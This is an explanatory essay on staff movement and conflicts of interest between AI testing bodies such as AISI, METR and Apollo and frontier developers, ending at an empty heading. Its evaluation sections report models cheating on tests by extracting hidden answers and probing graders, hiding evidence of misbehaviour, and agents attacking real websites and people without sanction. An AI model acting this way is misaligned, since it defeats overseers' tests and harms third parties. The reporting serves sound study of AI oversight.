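# The revolving door between AI evaluators and frontier developers

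## What the revolving door is, and who tests frontier AI

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a body that judges companies and the companies it judges. Writers on government use the phrase for bank examiners who leave to work for a bank, and for bank lawyers who leave to write rules for banks. In artificial intelligence, the companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator is any person or body outside a developer that tests its AI systems or reviews its safety claims. Evaluators and developers need the same people, those who understand how large models behave and how to find their limits.

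Moves in either direction raise fears of capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. An evaluator who moves to a developer may have judged that company more gently while hoping for the job, and she takes her knowledge of the tests with her. Someone who moves from a developer to an evaluator brings skills that a testing body can hardly get elsewhere, along with old friendships and perhaps shares in the former employer. In February 2024, for instance, the British government's testing institute, AISI, announced that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind. A developer could also take on a whole team at once by buying an evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, now evaluates OpenAI's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire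 for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

There are two opposed hypotheses about how the prospect of a job affects overseers who have not yet left. The rent-seeking hypothesis is that overseers go easy on companies to win jobs or favours from them. If so, the harm occurs before the move, when overseers tone down findings or don't look for problems. The human-capital hypothesis is that overseers work harder or more strictly to build or display skills that employers pay for, since a company that faces inspections has good reason to hire whoever is best at finding faults.

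A building inspector who wants to work for a large construction firm might pass a doubtful staircase to win the managers' goodwill. Or she might find a crack that her colleagues missed, to show the managers that she could help them find the next one before the city does.

### Payment, shares and jobs

The prospect of a job is one of several interests that can bias an evaluator's judgement, and people often conflate them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists it with two others: relying on the company under test for contracts, and holding its shares or receiving bonuses tied to its results.

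When a client pays the organisation that evaluates it, the whole organisation has a conflict of interest, because everyone there depends on the client's money, including people who would never take a job with the client. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and that ignored signs of fraud.

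Shares have an identifiable owner and a known value, and the owner can declare them, sell them or step aside from the work. In AI, some evaluators also hold shares because they moved from developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some evaluators will come from AI companies and usually cannot cash out their equity until a certain period has passed.

A hoped-for job is harder to detect than either. Before an application or an offer, there is nothing to disclose, and the evaluator may hardly have admitted to herself that she wants the job. Fixing one conflict also doesn't necessarily fix the others. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators, to which each large developer might contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly, but evaluators would be as free as before to take jobs at companies they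 had tested.

### Four evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, which funds it, and grew out of the first international AI Safety Summit, in 2023. In its review of its first year, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported evaluating 16 models. The work ranged from automated question sets to trials that measure whether access to a model helps a novice with a potentially harmful task. It had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

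AISI has no general legal power to require these tests. In 2025 it described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and it has since added a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. The government said in 2024 that it planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which the institute called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it would need. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the backers of a research fund that AISI leads. Both supply computing resources, which is not the same as paying for tests but gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

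AISI's findings go to governments first. The institute does not certify any model as safe, and it withholds some results because they are sensitive. Its published findings can be unwelcome to a developer. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through the software or suppliers it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

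Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is federally funded and belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It develops tests and supports technical standards. Axios' *Scoop* reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the post.

In the United States, too, developers have given testers access voluntarily. Callahan reported in the trade outlet Forkast that the government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for public release in June 2026 under a voluntary framework for testing models before launch. CAISI informs officials and publishes some of its work jointly with AISI, including a test of OpenAI's o1 before its 2024 release and a 2026 assessment of the Kimi K3 model's cyber abilities. The two institutes' 2024 founding agreement also provided for exchanges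 of expert staff, which raise none of the worries above because the staff move between overseers.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with AISI among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept significant amounts of free tokens from the companies. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of a model. METR therefore has no developer fees to lose, but a developer it offended could still raise its costs by ending the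 free tokens, and could give it less to study.

METR arranges access with each developer separately, including access to some models that the public does not know exist. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) states that only the researchers directly involved may know which unreleased model they are testing and for whom, and that they refer to it by codename. Yet METR also writes for the public, as well as for governments and companies, and its verdicts can be blunt. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised, among other things, the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on.

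Apollo Research, the commercial evaluator of the four, specialises in scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. It started with charitable funding. Apollo Research (2024) was still seeking long-term, seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and complained about how much time its leaders spent on fundraising. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By then it had raised money from investors to build its product business, but philanthropy would continue to support part of its governance work and research.

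Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any fee that depends on the result. The company also builds software for monitoring AI coding agents and prioritizes customers at the frontier of developing or using them. Apollo can therefore evaluate a frontier developer that also buys its software. The developer usually sees Apollo's findings first, and some of them reach the public through the developer's own safety publications, as Callahan describes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a newer arrangement, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and report publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

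### Voluntary access as a rival cause of leniency

Anyone can test a model after its release by paying to use it, but the developer decides who gets access to an unreleased model, the records of its training and the staff who built it. There are partial exceptions. Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out situations that require an independent assessment. But the British and American testing described above depends on the developers' agreement, and so does the work of METR and Apollo.

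This permission matters more for more ambitious tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a website for sharing AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It recommends placing evaluators inside the developer with the access of an employee. That may well be right scientifically, but it also makes evaluators depend more on the developer's goodwill.

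OpenAI's recent arrangements illustrate how much the host controls. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on OpenAI's premises. They had two days at first, and further invitations brought the total to six. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the programme that followed, which gives Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another research organisation, different terms. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's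 team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Responding to criticism of such limits, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to meet people outside the approved list.

Evaluators have to bargain for these terms. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access and scope. METR's next assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems is still awaiting agreement on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second project in early 2027, with broader access than the first.

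An evaluator in this position has reason to be agreeable even if nobody on its staff wants to work for the developer. If it writes a harsh report or demands records that the company would rather keep private, it might not be invited back. Without invitations, it has less to publish and so less to show its donors or customers. A government institute has no customers to lose, but it also needs to see models early to be useful to ministers. This pressure can exist without any threat, because both sides know that the developer controls access.

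It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. METR published criticism of Anthropic even though it relies on the company for access. OpenAI chose METR again within months of the Hugging Face investigation, although for a narrower study than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they allow Apollo to explain how redactions limit its conclusions. Developers have a reason to make such concessions, because praise from an evaluator known to be lenient would not be credible. However, these are only a few public cases, and any question an evaluator dropped during negotiations would not appear in the published record.

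The effect of the revolving door is hard to isolate because dependence on access and hope of a job can produce the same lenient report. Dependence on access should make the whole organisation lenient, including people who will stay for their entire careers, towards any developer whose cooperation it needs. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, leniency should come from the individuals who might leave and favour the companies that might hire them. The remedies also differ. A ban on taking a job with a developer for a year or two after leaving would not reduce dependence on access, and a legal right to test unreleased models would not make the job less attractive.

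## Who has moved, and what the jobs pay

The rent-seeking hypothesis is about individuals, so testing it requires knowing which evaluators went to which developers. The public record covers only a handful of people, nearly all of them leaders. The table lists the best-documented moves in both directions, though a move is not in itself evidence of leniency.

| Person | Role at the evaluator | Came from | Went to | Dates | Had the person judged the developer? |
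|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Founding director, US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | White House | Anthropic | Early 2024 to February 2025 | Her institute had an agreement to test Anthropic's models; her own part in any findings is unknown |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research Director, then Chief Scientist, AISI | OpenAI, then DeepMind | A new nonprofit that he is founding; still advises AISI | Started April 2024; announced his departure in 2026 | AISI tests both former employers' models, and he advised on evaluations |
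| Jade Leung | Chief Technology Officer, AISI | OpenAI | Vice-Chair of AISI, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford | Left the full-time post at the end of September 2026 | AISI tests OpenAI's models; her own part in any findings is unknown |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive, METR | DeepMind, then OpenAI | Still at METR | Since 2022 | METR has assessed both former employers |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as director, CAISI | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Unknown | A few days in April 2026 | No, he was out too soon |

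Only Kelly left an evaluator for a frontier developer. The other four worked for developers before joining an evaluator, and none is reported to have gone back.

### Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute for its first year. During that time, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, Insurance Journal reported. She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's biography of her.

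Of the five cases, Kelly's comes closest to what critics of the revolving door fear, because she went from heading a public testing body to working for a company that had agreed to let that body test its models. But she is a lawyer and economic policy official who had worked on AI policy in President Biden's White House and, before that, in an investment business owned by the bank Capital One. As director she could influence the terms of the institute's dealings with Anthropic, but technical staff do the detailed work of probing a model.

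She also had an ordinary reason to leave, since Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his plans for the institute were unclear. This may explain why she left, but not why she chose Anthropic, and the accounts of her departure don't include when she and the company first discussed a job. Researchers could look for favouritism by comparing how the institute treated Anthropic with how it treated OpenAI, which had the same kind of agreement and did not hire her.

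### From developers to evaluators

Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. He was also uneasy that safety research inside a company can speed up AI progress overall. At AISI he first spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and he also advised on evaluations.

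Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalled that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the developers. He now calls this a "bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at the companies work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

People who come from a developer may therefore also bring its assumptions about which risks and methods matter, and selling their shares would not remove those assumptions. Irving says his own faded once he worked elsewhere, though this is one person's description of himself. He is leaving AISI for family reasons and plans to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

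Leung came to AISI from OpenAI and helped build the institute's technical research. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up her full-time work because of personal circumstances. It described her government career without mentioning OpenAI.

She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI at the same time. The AI minister credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, a scheme to attract data centres, and with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine. One of the leaders of Britain's testing institute was therefore also helping the government promote the industry. A government that wants investment from developers has reason to avoid quarrels with them, even if nobody at AISI had ever worked for one.

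METR's *Beth Barnes* gives the most detailed account of what someone who has worked for a developer can bring to an evaluator. It describes Barnes's work on forecasting AI progress at DeepMind and her later work at OpenAI checking code-writing models for misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) before release. She now heads METR and oversees model evaluations. METR has piloted risk assessments with both companies.

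When Barnes left OpenAI, she owned shares in the company and signed an agreement not to disparage it. She later wrote on an online forum that she had sold all the shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but she could sell only occasionally, and OpenAI did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she had instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their value. Her case closely matches Koivula and Tlaie's general warning about shares that evaluators cannot cash out. The pledge reduced her financial interest in OpenAI's success, but she kept a stake in the remaining 20% until she could sell.

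OpenAI has since told her by email that it would release her from the promise not to disparage it. Barnes does not recall that the risk of a financial penalty ever affected her decisions. She thinks that having signed probably did have some effect, because she wanted developers to see her as someone who keeps agreements and whom they could trust with confidential information. In her experience, other things do more to discourage criticism:

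- Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside a company.
- Companies have informal power over critics. They can become less keen to collaborate, for instance, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
- Researchers often prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Like dependence on access, these pressures can affect people who have no wish to work for OpenAI.

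### Collin Burns and the directorship of CAISI

Burns, a researcher, had joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, and had also worked at OpenAI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he was out after four days and attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic.

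MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet, cited a Washington Post report that the administration asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department described the episode differently. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to go in another direction. The two accounts conflict over whether Burns had really started the job, but not over the motive, because the official gave none.

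Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mitchell also cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model despite the dispute.

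People usually worry that someone in Burns's position would go easy on former colleagues, or on a company whose shares he still owned, but neither account mentions this. If the Post's report is right, the White House objected to his association with a company it was fighting, which is a question of political loyalty. The government could have addressed a worry about leniency by keeping him out of decisions on Anthropic while he ran the rest of the institute.

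The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether former developer staff make lenient evaluators. It may discourage other researchers from leaving a developer for a government testing body, since they now have reason to fear losing the new job because of where they used to work.

Fall had no such history. He came from MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When he resigned in turn, MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, would take over as acting head.

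### Trustees and policy officials

Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar's move to Anthropic is a related but different case, because he had overseen the company from within. In January 2026 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the company's directors. Later that year Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust to become the company's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations.

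If a trustee were lenient, it would show in his choice of board members or in how hard he pressed the company's leaders. Trustees don't test models, so outsiders would have no test report to check. His conflict of interest could also be stronger than an evaluator's, because only one employer could offer him a job in the business he oversees, whereas AISI and METR each deal with several developers. There is no public evidence that Cuéllar's hopes of a job affected anything he did as a trustee.

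Another group consists of policy officials and advisers, including Matt Clifford, a former British government adviser who joined Anthropic. Cuéllar also belonged to this group because he co-led California's working group on frontier AI. Officials and advisers can favour developers through the laws they propose or the contracts they support, but they don't usually decide what a test found. Counting them as evaluators would make the movement from testing to developers look larger than the evidence shows. Kelly, a policy official who headed a testing body, is a borderline case.

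### Salaries

METR's salaries are high for a nonprofit. In 2024 METR advertised technical jobs at $209,000 to $555,000 a year. In March 2026 it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more for exceptional researchers. On its careers page METR calls its base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

Even so, METR has struggled to recruit. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a 2026 Business Insider report that about 35 people worked at METR and that it advertised jobs paying up to $503,000. Barnes told Business Insider that METR lacked talent rather than money. Since then METR has secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. That would cover 35 base salaries at the top of the March range for about four and a half years, which supports her explanation.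 But METR's salaries may also be too low for the people it most wants, especially if they already own shares in a developer.

Government institutes pay even less and have no shares to offer, so they compete for staff in other ways. Irving, for example, praised AISI for its access to senior decision-makers and its influence on policy.

Published figures for developers' pay are less reliable than a job advert. Pin's *ai compensation salary guide*, citing the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, lists the median total pay for a software engineer at OpenAI in 2026 as $795,000. This is not directly comparable with METR's range, which covers only base salary, because total pay normally includes shares. Pin lists total pay for machine-learning engineers at ordinary companies as $170,000 to $245,000. By these figures, METR pays well above most of the market, and only a small group of companies can easily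 offer more.

### Shares

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported an offer price of $83 and a first-day closing price of $97.17. OpenAI has not listed, though Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that it was considering a 2027 listing.

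Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* (2026) cites CNBC's calculation that employees held shares worth about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of roughly $44 million each. A METR researcher on $450,000 a year would need almost 98 years to earn that much before tax.

Individual holdings differ widely from the average, and estimates of the distribution vary. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the number of early hires with at least $100 million at 400 or more, while Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated about 600. Hill also estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 people had $1 million or more, even counting former employees. Sacra included only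 vested shares, which staff have already earned the right to keep, and assumed a somewhat lower company value.

Both firms used models because Anthropic's filing for the listing does not disclose what individuals own. The filing does give a total for stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* (2026) reported that option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September and could buy their shares for an average of $2.91 a share.

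An evaluator who joins Anthropic today can expect to gain far less than the average, because the largest gains went to people who joined when the options were cheap. Options granted up to the end of 2023 let staff buy shares for an average of 52 cents. People who join now will probably receive shares valued near the market price, and those shares would have to rise a great deal further to produce a similar fortune. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that early employees in very junior roles should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. The financial incentive for evaluators to move may therefore have been strongest in 2023 and 2024, although few people could have known then how much the shares would be worth.

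Shares also discourage experienced researchers from leaving developers for the testing bodies that need them. Benson said very few employees had left Anthropic, because they understood what they might give up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* (2026).

The listing may loosen this hold. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 financial year results. Some may then feel rich enough to work for a government institute or a nonprofit. They might still own shares when they arrive, but they should find it easier than Barnes did to remove the conflict of interest, because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

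### Why the known cases give no rate

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often evaluators leave for developers. A list of known moves leaves out everyone who stayed or went to a university, another nonprofit or a company outside AI. It also favours prominent people. Journalists wrote about Kelly and Burns, and the Cabinet Office issued a news release about Leung, but an engineer who leaves AISI for a developer may only update a LinkedIn profile.

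This gap matters because researchers and engineers run the tests and write up the findings. No public census tracks where technical staff go after leaving AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo, so the table can't show whether moves to developers are rare or routine among them.

To calculate a rate, someone would need a full list of everyone who has done testing work at each evaluator, including current staff, with their start and end dates. For each person who left, the list would also need the next employer, whether the person had tested that employer's models, and how recently. Someone could then calculate how many people move to developers per hundred person-years of evaluation work, and how many of them join a company whose models they had tested.

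A count of evaluators who join developers would need a comparison group, because developers also hire many machine-learning researchers who have never evaluated anything for an outside body. If university researchers with similar skills join developers just as often as METR's staff do, then working as an evaluator does not make a job offer more likely. The count would also have to combine several evaluation organisations over several years before a change in the rate meant much, since one departure from an organisation of 35 people is almost 3% of its staff.

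Outsiders could gather part of this from professional profiles, as MeriTalk did to date Burns's time at Anthropic. But profiles rarely show whose models a person tested, and METR restricts who knows which unreleased model a researcher is working on. The evaluators have these records and could publish how many staff leave for developers each year, and how many of those had recently tested their new employer's models, without naming anyone.

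## Where an evaluator can be lenient or strict

The prospect of a job can affect an evaluation only where the evaluator has a choice. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it faced choices at every stage, from selecting the tasks to publishing the result. A lenient evaluator makes a model look safer, or its developer more careful, than the evidence warrants. In tests of dangerous abilities, leniency usually means a low score, though the developer may want high scores for its advertising.

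According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also supplied a guide to running the model in its Codex software and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

### Choosing the tasks

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 50% of the time. The set has 228 tasks, but The Decoder reported that only five are meant to take 16 hours or more. A very capable model's estimate therefore depends heavily on a few long tasks, and METR considers measurements in that range unreliable.

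A lenient evaluator could pick tasks it expects the model to fail, or leave out a whole kind of danger. METR concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and gave less attention to its alignment, because it thinks limited capability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control. Other specialists can argue with that choice because METR explained it, but they could hardly notice a test an evaluator had considered and silently dropped.

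A very hard test can also mislead. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing hacking ability, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have published a reassuring score of zero.

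Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a faulty router setting let the models reach protected parts of Zero Energy from the start. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. AISI disclosed all this itself, and outsiders without access to the simulation would have struggled to find the router fault.

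### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can during a test. The evaluator chooses the instructions, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model act on a computer. It also sets time and token limits. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computation changed both the capability it measured and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving.

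The Zero Energy results suggest how much a cap can matter. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A 40-hour limit would have cut off at least six of those runs, lowering the success rate from 100% to below 50%. AISI presented the results as a minimum and said that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them.

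At this stage, an evaluator could be lenient simply by stopping early. It would truthfully report that the model had failed, and only someone who knew the limits of the test could object. The developer might know from its own tests that the model can do better, but it has little reason to complain about a reassuring result. Another evaluator with the same access could repeat the test with a larger budget. After release, many more people could try, though usually with the developer's safeguards switched on.

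However, an evaluator may have a good reason to restrict a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its usual test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In July 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one such test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Such restrictions may lower a model's score, and an outsider who saw only the score could mistake the evaluator's caution for leniency.

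### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold.

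METR then estimated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 20 hours. Discarding the four cheating runs leaves three successes in six, or 50%, which suggests a horizon of about 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon appears to be longer than 20 hours. METR's estimates combine results from many tasks, but the choice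 affects them in the same way.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both. There are arguments for each rule. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so METR normally records a failure. But someone worried about what an AI agent could achieve in the real world might care more that it reached its goal than that it broke the rules. Discarding the disputed runs avoids that argument, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

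In a safety assessment, 11.3 hours is the most reassuring of the three estimates. A lenient evaluator could have published it alone and defended that as standard practice. METR followed its standard rule but gave all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust. The example shows how much discretion a scorer has, but gives no reason to think METR used that discretion to help OpenAI.

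Carelessness by METR would not necessarily have helped OpenAI, because a cheating attempt that METR overlooked could count as an honest success and raise the time horizon. Readers need the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, to look for missed cheating and score the runs again. Otherwise they have to trust METR's count of cheating attempts.

The problem extends beyond METR. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Other scoring choices make little difference. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy. AISI left that run out, and counting it as a failure would have changed the result from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12.

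### From scores to conclusions

A time horizon does not show whether a model is too dangerous to release. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR trusted none of its three time-horizon estimates, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

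An evaluator could be lenient here by accepting a developer's evidence too readily, or by concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold just because there is no proof that it has. Another specialist with the same scores could check METR's reasoning. The public can examine the trend but has to rely on METR's judgement of any scores that OpenAI kept private.

Evaluators have more room for judgement in how they word their findings. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR called it "a reassuring sign" that these faults had been found, because OpenAI would then probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. Given the same facts, another evaluator might have opened with a warning that the model hides what it does. METR also warned that if future models show far fewer faults, they may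 have learned to evade detection.

If a report includes the evidence, readers can compare its summary with the observations behind it, which makes slanted wording easier to detect than weak elicitation. But officials and journalists who read only the summary may miss the slant.

### Redactions and publication

Developers have legitimate reasons to remove trade secrets and security details from a report. A lenient evaluator would also let them remove embarrassing facts, or would fail to warn readers that a cut affects the conclusion. Usually only the evaluator and the developer have seen both versions, so nobody else can tell whether the evaluator was lenient.

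A second organisation can help readers judge redactions if it sees the full text. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, including five passages missing from the public version, and METR reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. Readers then had an outside opinion on the redactions, though they still could not see the missing passages.

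OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a condition METR had also disclosed in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

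METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discloses that Anthropic had an even broader power, the power to veto publication. The review was published without redactions. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that the review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, outsiders could have noticed that the review never appeared and asked why.

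An evaluator can quietly abandon an unwelcome report without leaving a visible gap, unless it announced the work beforehand. A public list of evaluations in progress would make abandoned reports easier to detect, although developers might object to revealing that unreleased models exist.

### METR's disclosure about working relationships

In May 2026, METR acknowledged in the executive summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". The report came from a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said this reliance had affected both the design of the process and smaller judgement calls along the way.

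The clearest effect on the design was that any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell from the four companies named whether a fifth started and withdrew.

One of the smaller judgement calls was METR's relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the redacted information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a specific note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

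Leaving out a weak, marginal claim is ordinary editing. It would be lenient if METR had kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, but outsiders would need to see the drafts to check. Letting a company withdraw without public notice is more serious because readers might never learn that it refused to continue.

METR stood by its conclusions and noted that the companies had no right to approve the public report, which gave it more independence than in some earlier work. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The disclosure is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator's need for cooperation can influence its choices, but nothing in it suggests that anyone on the staff was hoping for a job.

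### Two strict findings

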